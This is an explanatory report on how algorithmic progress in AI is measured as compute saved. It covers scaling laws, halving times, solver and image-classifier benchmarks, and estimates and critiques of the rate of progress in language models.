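# Algorithmic progress in AI, and whether new architectures and automated research can speed it up

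## How better methods are measured as saved computation

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement in the methods developers use to build AI systems, as distinct from growth in the computing power they use. Researchers usually measure it by how much computation the better methods save. If a new training method gets the same test result as an old one with half the arithmetic, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) counts the new method as twice as good.

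The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, lists three inputs to progress in the most capable systems: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is comparatively easy to measure, because anyone who knows the hardware and the length of a training run can estimate the number of operations. For the most compute-intensive models, that number has grown about fivefold a year. Algorithms have no such natural unit. Published estimates of how much they reduce the compute needed each year range from 3× to 60×, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI. It is therefore unclear how fast algorithms have improved, and whether anyone, or any automated system, can raise that pace. People who disagree about either question are often measuring different things.

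### Training a language model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers split the training text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. The model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed pattern of calculations that uses them. At each position in the text, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens.

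Loss measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again. That comes to six operations per parameter per token:

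C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. D counts tokens as the run uses them, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, so a passage that the model goes through twice counts twice. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind built in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and went through 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

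### The scaling law

Chinchilla was the product of an attempt to predict loss in advance. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss, and the researchers estimated the five constants E, A, B, α and β from their runs. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. It is above zero because most sentences could have continued in more than one way, and no model can predict with certainty which way the writer chose. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, because even a perfectly trained model of that size falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the loss added by stopping after a finite amount of text. Both terms shrink slowly.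 If α were one third, for example, a developer would need eight times as many parameters to halve A/N^α.

The formula's constants depend on how the models are built. A better method may lower A or B, or it may raise the exponents, in which case the saving grows with the scale of training. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to diffusion models, which generate text by a different process. For these models, the best use of a given budget is to train on 2.2 to 6.7 times more data with a correspondingly smaller model.

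The formula also shows how a developer can save compute without changing the model's architecture. For a fixed amount of compute C, one split between model size and training text gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in about equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should use roughly 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. Earlier advice had been 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. To test their finding, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The improvement may not be due entirely to the split, because the team also changed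 the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) and made small changes to the tokens. Using the formula alone, Ho and colleagues estimated that the better split reduced the compute needed for the largest models of the time by a factor of 2 to 4.

### From a saving to a rate

Suppose an old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain result and a new one needs 2.5 × 10^21. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two, 4×, meaning that the old method needs four times as much compute to get the same result.

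*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to measure an improvement in terms of compute. Researchers train one model with the old method and another with the improvement, using the same compute C for both, and record each model's performance. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to match the improved model, and divide C′ by C. In the paper's example, C is 2.5 × 10^21 and C′ is 10^22, so the ratio is 4.

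C′ is hard to measure because often nobody has done the training run it describes. Davidson and colleagues therefore mostly estimated lower bounds from published results. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests exceeds 20×.

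A fair comparison must also let the old method use extra compute in the way that helps it most. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) proposes a model design with an extra pass that raises training compute to 1.253 times the baseline's. A baseline model of the same size needs 1.38 times as many tokens to reach the same loss, so the gain at fixed model size is 1.38 divided by 1.253, or 1.10×. But if the extra compute can go toward a larger baseline model instead of more tokens, the two designs perform about equally well.

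Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated baseline. A developer who spends 10^22 FLOP on the new method in the example has 4 × 10^22 FLOP of effective compute relative to the old method. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI made an early estimate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Between 2012 and 2018, the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold and the methods for one image-recognition task had become 25 times more efficient. They multiplied the two figures to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. The estimate is speculative, as they said, because it applies a figure from image recognition to game-playing and language systems. Some later writers use the term more broadly. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, effective compute also includes the effect of falling hardware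 prices.

To turn a gain into a rate one needs the time it took. If the fourfold gain in the example took 16 months, the compute requirement halved twice in that period, and the halving time is 8 months. For a halving time of h months,

yearly factor = 2^(12/h)

and, going the other way, h is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor.

| Halving time | Fall in required compute per year |
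|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4× |
| 16 months | 1.7× |
| 12 months | 2× |
| 8 months | 2.8× |
| 6 months | 4× |
| 3 months | 16× |
| 2 months | 64× |

When the halving time is short, a small change in it has a large effect on the yearly factor. Shortening it from three months to two, for example, quadruples the factor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives its higher figure both as 60× a year and as a halving time of two months. Economists often prefer a continuous growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts a halving time of 8.4 months into a rate of 0.99 per year. That rate corresponds to a yearly factor of 2.7×, not the roughly 2× a reader would get by taking it as 99% annual growth.

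Savings from separate sources multiply, so their halving rates add. If better methods halve a model's required parameters every 24 months and its required tokens every 12, the compute it requires halves every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

### What a published rate includes

Few researchers rerun old methods. Most take models that developers have already released, estimate how much of the improvement growth in compute would explain, and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to how economists estimate productivity as the part of economic growth not explained by labour and capital. The remainder includes the effects of everything that changed besides compute, such as the training text.

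Software progress includes both better algorithms and better data, since either can let a developer reach the same result with less compute. A new way of encoding word order inside the model is algorithmic progress, while removing junk pages from the training text is an improvement in data. Most published estimates measure software progress but are generally labeled as algorithmic progress. One writer in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI whose contributors speak only for themselves, thinks that label is probably wrong because better data may account for most of the saving.

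Cheaper hardware belongs in neither category. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of that fall came from chips that do more operations per dollar, and only the drop in the number of operations needed came from better methods.

Training efficiency is also separate from inference efficiency, which concerns the compute a finished model uses each time it answers. Chinchilla improved both. It predicted better than Gopher for the same training compute, and it took less compute to run because it had a quarter of the parameters. But a method can also improve one and worsen the other. One technique that Davidson and colleagues examined has a model write 100 solutions to a mathematics problem while a second model picks the best. On one benchmark, this improved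 results as much as increasing training compute more than 26 times, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay that disputes the faster estimates, quotes three well-known rates with halving times between six and eight months. Two of them concern training and one concerns inference, so their similarity is poor evidence that any of them is right.

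### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and Pilz and colleagues report that two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. That saving includes any gains from better hardware. Frontier progress is the rise in the best capability that any model has reached. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale, which is a simplification, and found that the top score rose by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

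In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a single improvement both lets small developers reach existing capabilities for less money and gives the largest developers more performance for the same spending. Once performance on a task is close to its maximum, only the first benefit remains. Classifiers of handwritten digits, for example, have been above 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better method can do little except make them cheaper.

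Catch-up is much easier to measure than the share of gains in the top score that comes from better methods, since measuring catch-up takes only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. The top score also rises with compute, so isolating the share due to methods requires estimating how well the old methods would have done with today's compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* points out that if somebody had actually trained a model that way, later models that matched it with less compute would be further cases of catch-up. Researchers usually train several small models with the old method instead and extrapolate their scaling law.

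The rate of catch-up can differ from the rate of progress at the frontier. Unlike the first developer to reach a capability, one that is catching up can train on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation) and knows from the start that the goal is reachable. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that compute has driven most of the advance at the frontier, and that technical progress has had its largest effects below it. The catch-up rate is therefore weak evidence about how quickly the best models would improve if compute stopped growing.

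### Abilities that older methods lacked

A compute-equivalent gain can be calculated only if the old method could match the new one with enough compute. In the scaling law, loss never falls below E, however large N and D become. If a task requires something the old method cannot achieve at any size, C′ does not exist and the ratio is undefined. For example, a model that accepts only text cannot take a photograph as input, even with more training.

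In less extreme cases the saving can be estimated, but the estimate is unstable. Hernandez and Brown considered scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, and thought this could easily have taken a thousand times the compute or more. Savings like this go unobserved because measurement normally starts once some system has the ability, so they believed that efficiency figures understate progress. The estimate also depends on the performance threshold chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that an easy threshold makes better methods look unimportant, since more compute soon brings old models up to it, while a hard one attributes nearly all of the gain to methods.

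The gain from a method can vary so much between tasks that a single figure conveys little. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human demonstrations and preferences, Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 3,900× for following instructions, more than 130× on some other language tests, and nothing on many. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* therefore treats such training as separate from efficiency, along with newer models' long step-by-step reasoning and use of images. A commenter on the essay objected that a small model with this further training can match a larger one without it, which is a saving like any other. That seems right when the larger model exists or someone could plausibly build it, but it is harder to apply to advanced mathematics, which the commenter describes as far out of reach for the older models. When a comparison yields only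 an astronomical number, Hernandez and Brown recommend studying the whole curve of performance against compute.

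## Measured progress in solvers, image recognition and game playing

In many parts of computing, researchers can measure how much methods have improved by running an old program and a new one on the same machine. The longest records come from solvers, programs that find the best answer to a problem written as equations and constraints. Machine learning has a shorter record, and it is harder to interpret because a trained model is only approximately right and its accuracy depends on how long its developers trained it.

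### Old and new solvers on one computer

A linear program is a problem of choosing values for variables to minimise a total, such as the cost of a delivery plan, while keeping other quantities within limits. The total and the other quantities are all weighted sums of the variables. In a mixed-integer program, some variables, such as the number of lorries to send, must also be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder.

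Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared commercial solvers from about 2001 with those of 2020 on the same modern desktop computer. Different solvers suit different problems, so for each problem they took the fastest solver of each generation. On problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours, the new software was about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs. To measure hardware separately, they ran old code on a Pentium III and on the modern machine, which was about 20 times faster. Averaged over 20 years, solving time halved about every 6 years through better linear programming software, every 3.5 years through better mixed-integer software and every 4.6 years through faster hardware.

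The 50× figure leaves out most of the mixed-integer problems, because the old solvers finished only 105 of 339 within a day. In the newest collection, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems that the new ones could solve, typically in under two minutes. There is no good way to include such failures in an average, because the result depends on the time limit. If the old solver is assumed to finish exactly at the limit, the overall gain on that collection is 37× with a one-hour limit and 335× with a 24-hour limit. Koch and colleagues therefore reported the failures separately. They also warned that companies tune their solvers to these public collections, which may make the new software look better than it is.

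Other estimates for the same kind of problem are far higher. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites an estimate that mixed-integer solvers became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, not counting hardware. Hernandez and Brown plotted 21 years of releases of two commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, and found that speed doubled every 13 months on 1,892 problems. These estimates probably differ from Koch's 3.5 years partly because both include the 1990s. They also differ because the 13-month figure counts failures as taking 30,000 seconds. Hernandez and Brown add that Bob Bixby, who designed that benchmark, ran the company that sells Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains.

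In the older studies that Koch and colleagues review, hard problems gained the most. The 2002 version of CPLEX, for example, was about 12× faster than the 1997 version on average, but 528× faster on problems that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. According to Koch and colleagues, when a previously unsolvable problem is first solved, the reason is almost always a better algorithm. Typically, algorithms and hardware then both reduce the solving time until the problem is easy, and after that most of the remaining gains come from hardware.

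### New programs on old machines

The satisfiability problem (SAT) asks whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, used it for a contest between better software and better hardware. They ran three solvers from 2016–2019 on a computer from 1999, and three solvers from 1996–2003 on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. They also ran the two matching combinations, which gives four averages:

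| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one. But both combinations solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of the three solvers managed. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, but warned that other problems or solvers might give a different result.

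The four averages also make it hard to say how much progress was due to software, because new software added 41 solved problems on the 1999 computer and 111 on the 2019 computer. Some of the new solvers' advantage may come from being tuned for modern chips. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that such tuning is one reason.

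Linear solvers have since gone further in this direction. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that developers also use to train neural networks. *cuPDLPx* (2025) describes a linear solver designed for GPUs that is 3 to 4 times faster than an earlier GPU solver at moderate precision. Such a program would be of little use on a computer from 2001.

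### More than a hundred kinds of problem

Solvers may be unusual, because they are commercially valuable and many people work on them. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) points out that the evidence for this came from linear solvers alone. To get a broader sample, Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to identify 113 families of algorithms. Each family consists of all the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list.

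They did not run any programs to measure speed. For each family they compared how many steps the first and later algorithms need in the worst case, as a function of the problem's size n, and converted the ratio into a yearly rate:

yearly improvement = (old steps ÷ new steps)^(1/t) − 1

where t is the number of years. The result depends heavily on n. Suppose a program must find the closest match to some item among n others. Checking them one by one takes n steps, while a better method takes about log₂ n. The saving is 15× for a hundred items and about 4 million× for a hundred million.

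| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Rates of improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement at any of these sizes, in some cases because the first algorithm was already the best possible. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because the first algorithm needed exponentially many steps and a later one did not.

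Counting steps this way ignores constant factors, so an algorithm could look better by this measure but run slower in practice. Some fast methods for multiplying matrices have this problem, and Sherry and Thompson knew of no one who had implemented them. But when they reconstructed the full number of steps for 65% of the families, the improvements were nearly the same. More importantly for AI, they included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer. Training a neural network offers no such guarantee, so their percentages do not apply to it.

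### Image recognition

Researchers train and test image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with about 1.28 million for training. AlexNet, a neural network, set off a wave of interest in neural networks with its 2012 result on this test. Hernandez and Brown trained later classifiers, mostly from open-source code, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, which meant having the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. By 2019 the most efficient classifier, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy. By their estimate, the compute required had halved every 16 months. Moore's law, the tendency of the number of components on a chip to double about every two years, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

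EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet, and half as much compute for each pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much compute, so the total gain was only 4.3×.

Small choices in the test setup affected these figures considerably. Hernandez and Brown changed how quickly the training adjustments shrink over a run, and this alone often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models by 2 to 4 times. AlexNet also came within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×, not 44×. But raising the target to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network, gave nearly the same halving time, 17 months.

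Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the rate without retraining anything. They took published ImageNet results for more than a hundred models and fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on an effective compute budget and an effective data budget. The fitted compute budget, on a logarithmic scale, is

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(training compute)

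where training compute is relative to AlexNet's. A year of better methods adds 0.159 to C. To add the same amount with compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. After refitting the formula to random resamples of the data, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated an average halving time of 9 months. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6 to 25 months, so the yearly saving could be anything from 1.4× to 10×. They also assumed a constant rate, because they had too little data to tell whether the pace had changed.

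They think Hernandez and Brown's slower figure comes partly from choosing AlexNet's accuracy as the target. When they calculated halving times for several targets, they got 7.7 months for a model whose first guess is right 60% of the time and 0.7 months for one that is right 88% of the time. The second figure is so low mostly because 88% was far beyond the reach of older models.

Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the improvement in accuracy among algorithms, compute and data. As in the SAT contest, the share of each depends on which one changes first, so they averaged over every possible order. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger later model, algorithms accounted for 42% of the improvement, compute for 44% and data for 15%. Algorithms mattered more in the early years, accounting for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 but only 25% from ResNeXt-101 to a later model, BiT-L.

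Some improvements help at any scale, while others need a lot of compute to be useful. Erdil and Besiroglu cite experiments by the researcher Andrej Karpathy on a network from 1989 that read handwritten digits. With modern training techniques, he cut its error rate by more than half without using more compute or data. But a miniature vision transformer, a newer design, performed poorly when he limited it to the compute of the 1989 network.

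### Playing games and controlling simulated robots

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Experience may be the scarce input for a robot, because real machines are slow and break. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) therefore used learning curves from published papers to measure how much experience algorithms need to reach a fixed score. Across 57 Atari games, the number of video frames needed to match the early system DQN halved about every 11 months. With a stronger system, C51, as the target, the halving time was 18 months. For simulated robots, the halving time ranged from 4 to 9 months when the algorithm saw only images, and from 5 to 24 months when it received exact data from the simulation.

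These figures measure savings in experience, not compute. An algorithm can learn from less experience by using a larger network or going over the same experience several times, but both take more compute. Meanwhile, the experience used by the most ambitious Atari projects grew from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion. The best score rose about twice as fast without a limit on frames as it did under a limit of 200 million, so Dorner attributes roughly half of the progress to the additional experience.

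Hernandez and Brown found faster gains in other games, with the compute needed falling 8-fold in a year for Go and 5-fold in two months for the video game Dota 2. Each gain came largely from one research group improving its own recent system, which is easier than improving on a whole field's best work. An analysis cited by Erdil and Besiroglu found that hardware had contributed about twice as much as software to progress in chess, where programs have competed for decades.

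### Jumps and plateaus

Hernandez and Brown found the 13-month trend in solvers strikingly steady, which they attribute partly to averaging over many problems of varying difficulty. Progress on any one problem tends to come in a few large jumps. Sherry and Thompson give the example of finding which run of adjacent numbers in a list has the largest sum. Between 1977 and 1982, researchers reduced the number of steps needed for a list of n numbers from about n³ to n², then to n log n, and finally to n. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement alone cut the number of steps by a factor of about a million. No further improvement of this kind is possible, because any method must read the whole list.

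SAT solvers made a similar jump in the late 1990s, when programs that learn from failed attempts replaced ones that simply backtracked. Fichte and colleagues ran Donald Knuth's versions of both on the 2019 computer. The backtracking solver solved 4 of the 200 problems, and the learning solver solved 98. All three old solvers in the time leap contest already used some form of learning, so the contest didn't measure most of this jump. Software would have looked much more important if the contest had started with earlier solvers.

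A jump in performance can also come well after the idea behind it. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a chart by Bixby of mixed-integer solvers from 1990 to 2019, in which one version is almost ten times faster than the last. Its developers had added cutting planes, which are constraints that rule out fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. The chart labels this step "Mining Theoretical Backlog" because much of the mathematics already existed. Koch and colleagues write that by 2020 each new idea was helping a smaller share of problems, although every release still brought significant improvements.

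In Atari games, Dorner found almost no progress in sample efficiency during 2016. In 2017, researchers introduced algorithms that predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of just the average, and several improvements followed quickly. Dorner suggests that a breakthrough opens up a set of easy improvements, which researchers then use up. But not every measured gain reflects a new idea. Two of the best 2019 results for learning from very little experience came from essentially the same algorithm published in 2017, with different settings. Dorner attributes them mainly to renewed interest in that problem.

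## The rate for language models estimated from prediction loss

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models comes from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. Like Erdil and Besiroglu in image recognition, they fitted a formula to existing results. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, or fallen roughly 3× a year. The estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to Epoch AI, several analyses of whether AI could speed up its own development rely on this figure.

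### Models and test texts

Ho and colleagues needed a measure of performance that researchers had used for many years. They chose loss on three collections of text, WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and the older Penn Treebank. The two WikiText collections come from Wikipedia and share test articles. Papers usually report loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

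The dataset behind "Algorithmic progress in language models" covers more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, including 25 that were tested for the study itself. For 231 models, it has everything the formula requires: the loss, publication date, number of parameters and training set size. The analysis uses at most three models from each paper, so that a few papers don't dominate the result. It also leaves out distilled models and models that look up text while predicting, because these were expected to scale differently.

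### Adding the date to the scaling law

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, does not include the date. Ho and colleagues added it by assuming that better methods have the same effect as extra parameters and extra text:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are continuous growth rates. If g_D were 0.7, a billion tokens would be worth as much with next year's methods as two billion are with this year's. Putting these effective quantities into the scaling law gives

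L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−p × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−q × t)

where p = α × g_N and q = β × g_D. The researchers estimated α, β, p and q from the data, then divided to get the growth rates: g_N = p/α and g_D = q/β. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

As an invented example, suppose α is 0.08, p is 0.02, β is 0.05 and q is 0.04. Then g_N is 0.25, g_D is 0.80 and their sum is 1.05. The halving time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.05, or 7.9 months, and the compute saving is 2.9× a year.

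The result depends heavily on the exponents. In this example, a year of better methods lowers the data term of the formula by only about 4%. But a developer using the old methods would need 2.2 times as many tokens to get the same reduction, because more text helps so little when β is 0.05. If β were 0.10, the developer would need only 1.5 times as many.

### The estimated halving time

The estimates were 0.068 for α, 0.004 for p, 0.040 for β and 0.036 for q, which give a halving time of about 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues then refitted the formula to 100 random resamples of the data. The median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a saving of 2.7× per year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×.

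With these coefficients, almost all of the saving comes from data and very little from parameters, but this split is unreliable. Neither p nor q is statistically distinguishable from zero. When one is high in a resample, the other tends to be low, so the total is more stable than either one. Anson Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters.

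The team compared 15 versions of the formula by repeatedly leaving out one model and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred version has separate values of A and B for each test text and sets E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it. This version explained about 91% of the variation in loss among the left-out models. Pooling the ten best combinations of formula and fitting settings gave a similar median, 7.8 months, but a much wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months.

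As a check, Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched the loss of a particular older model with less compute. The halving time was about 15 months for models that matched Megatron-LM, 6 months for GPT-2 and 7 months for Gopher. They did not rely on these figures, because few models qualified for each comparison and the rate depended so much on which older model was matched.

### A saving of 22,000×

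Ho and colleagues extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 and calculated that better methods had improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Training compute had grown about a million-fold, so effective compute had grown about 22 billion-fold. The 22,000× figure uses a pooled halving time, which is slightly shorter than the 8.4 months from their preferred formula. That longer halving time would give only about 7,400× over nine years.

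Nobody has observed a saving of this size. Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000× in their data, partly because early researchers had little reason to train a model with so much compute. But Ho and colleagues also warn that the size of a gain can depend on the scale of training, so their work is not good evidence that a tiny model with modern methods could match a much larger old one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that growth in compute may explain most of the measured gain.

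### How much of the improvement came from compute

The share of the improvement in language models that came from better methods depends on both the halving time and how much compute developers added. To estimate this share, Ho and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, the same averaging over possible orders that Erdil and Besiroglu applied to image classifiers.

Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100 and a new one has 20. With the old methods and the new model's compute, the formula predicts 30. With the new methods and the old compute, it predicts 70. If we count compute first, it accounts for 70 points of the improvement and methods for the remaining 10. If we count methods first, they account for 30 points and compute for 50. The Shapley decomposition averages the two orders, so compute gets 60 of the 80 points, or 75%, and methods get 25%.

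Ho and colleagues did this for pairs of models, with four factors instead of two: more parameters, more data, and better use of each. The table combines the four into two. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time. The LSTM, a type of recurrent network, was the leading design for language modelling before the transformer, which most current language models use.

| Older and newer model | Larger models and more data | Better methods |
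|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) and LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) and GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) and transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) and Gopher | 87% | 13% |

Across all the pairs, scaling accounted for roughly 60–95% of the improvement and better methods for 5–40%. These shares come from the same fitted formula as the halving time, so any error in how the formula separates methods from compute affects them too. In the published version of their paper, Ho and colleagues say the results only weakly support the conclusion that compute mattered more.

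The share due to methods is smaller for the later pairs. Ho and colleagues think this is mainly because developers began to increase compute faster, which can lower the share even if methods improve at the same rate. GPT-2, for example, came only a year after the 2018 transformer and used far more compute. The transformer was worth almost two years of ordinary progress by their estimate. If the share had fallen because later ideas mattered less than the transformer, the rate of improvement should have dropped after it appeared, but they found no such drop.

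### Testing for a change of pace

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of improvement by letting the formula have different rates before and after a cut-off at the start of a year. They tried each year from 2016 to 2020. The median halving time was always shorter after the cut-off, but usually by very little. Only the 2017 cut-off gave a large difference.

They concluded that this was not strong evidence of a speed-up, because a lasting change at the start of 2017 should also have made a noticeable difference with cut-offs a year earlier or later. But the test could easily have missed a moderate change, because there were few models from before 2017 and splitting the data makes each estimate less certain. The test also does not measure the pace since 2023.

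### What else changed with the date

The effect of better methods is hard to separate from the effect of scale, because newer models also tend to be larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1× a year, and questions whether the measured gains depend on time at all.

Suppose every developer's training set grew by a factor of e, about 2.7, each year, and the data term in the formula fell by about 9% a year. A β of 0.05 and a q of 0.04 would fit this, and would mean that better methods cut the data needed by a factor of 2.2 each year. A β of 0.08 and a q of 0.01 would fit equally well, but the factor would be only 1.1. No number of such observations could show which pair was right. The effects of more data and better methods can be estimated separately only because real models from the same year vary a lot in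 size.

The formula assumes that methods improve at a constant exponential rate and save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time, so that newer methods could benefit more from scale. These versions predicted loss almost as well, with R² values (the share of variation explained) between 0.88 and 0.91, so the data provide little basis for deciding whether the proportion of compute saved depends on scale.

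Researchers also changed how they tested their models. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of better methods lowers perplexity by about 10%. But splitting words into fragments lowered the perplexity of one LSTM by about 30% with no change to its architecture, and cleaning up the test text improved another model's score by about 10%. Newer models can also use more of the preceding text when they predict a token. A rough calculation suggests that the yearly reduction in loss from this was 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues think that differences in testing mostly add noise, because the total improvement is too large for these differences to explain. They also note that longer context is itself partly a result of algorithmic progress.

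### Differences between laboratories

Comparing models of different sizes from the same year fairly measures the effect of size only if their developers had equally good methods. The formula assumes they did by making the effect of methods depend only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this rules out one company having better algorithms than another in the same year. He adds that developers probably choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. If so, the size of a model is related to the quality of its developer's methods.

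To work out the effect, Whitfill simplified the formula by ignoring the parameter term and setting E to zero. He then added a term ε for how much better one developer's methods are than the average for that date:

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − q × t − β × ε

Researchers cannot observe ε, so they leave it out when they fit the formula. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit will attribute part of the methods' effect to the data. The estimate of β will then be too high, and the estimated rate of progress, q/β, too low. This could happen if the companies with the largest datasets also have the best engineers. But a company with better methods might use less data because it needs less to beat its rivals. The estimate of β would then be too low and the estimated rate of progress too high.

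Whitfill measured the size of the error by simulating losses with the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 paper. He set the true rate of progress to 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions against taking the exact numbers too seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

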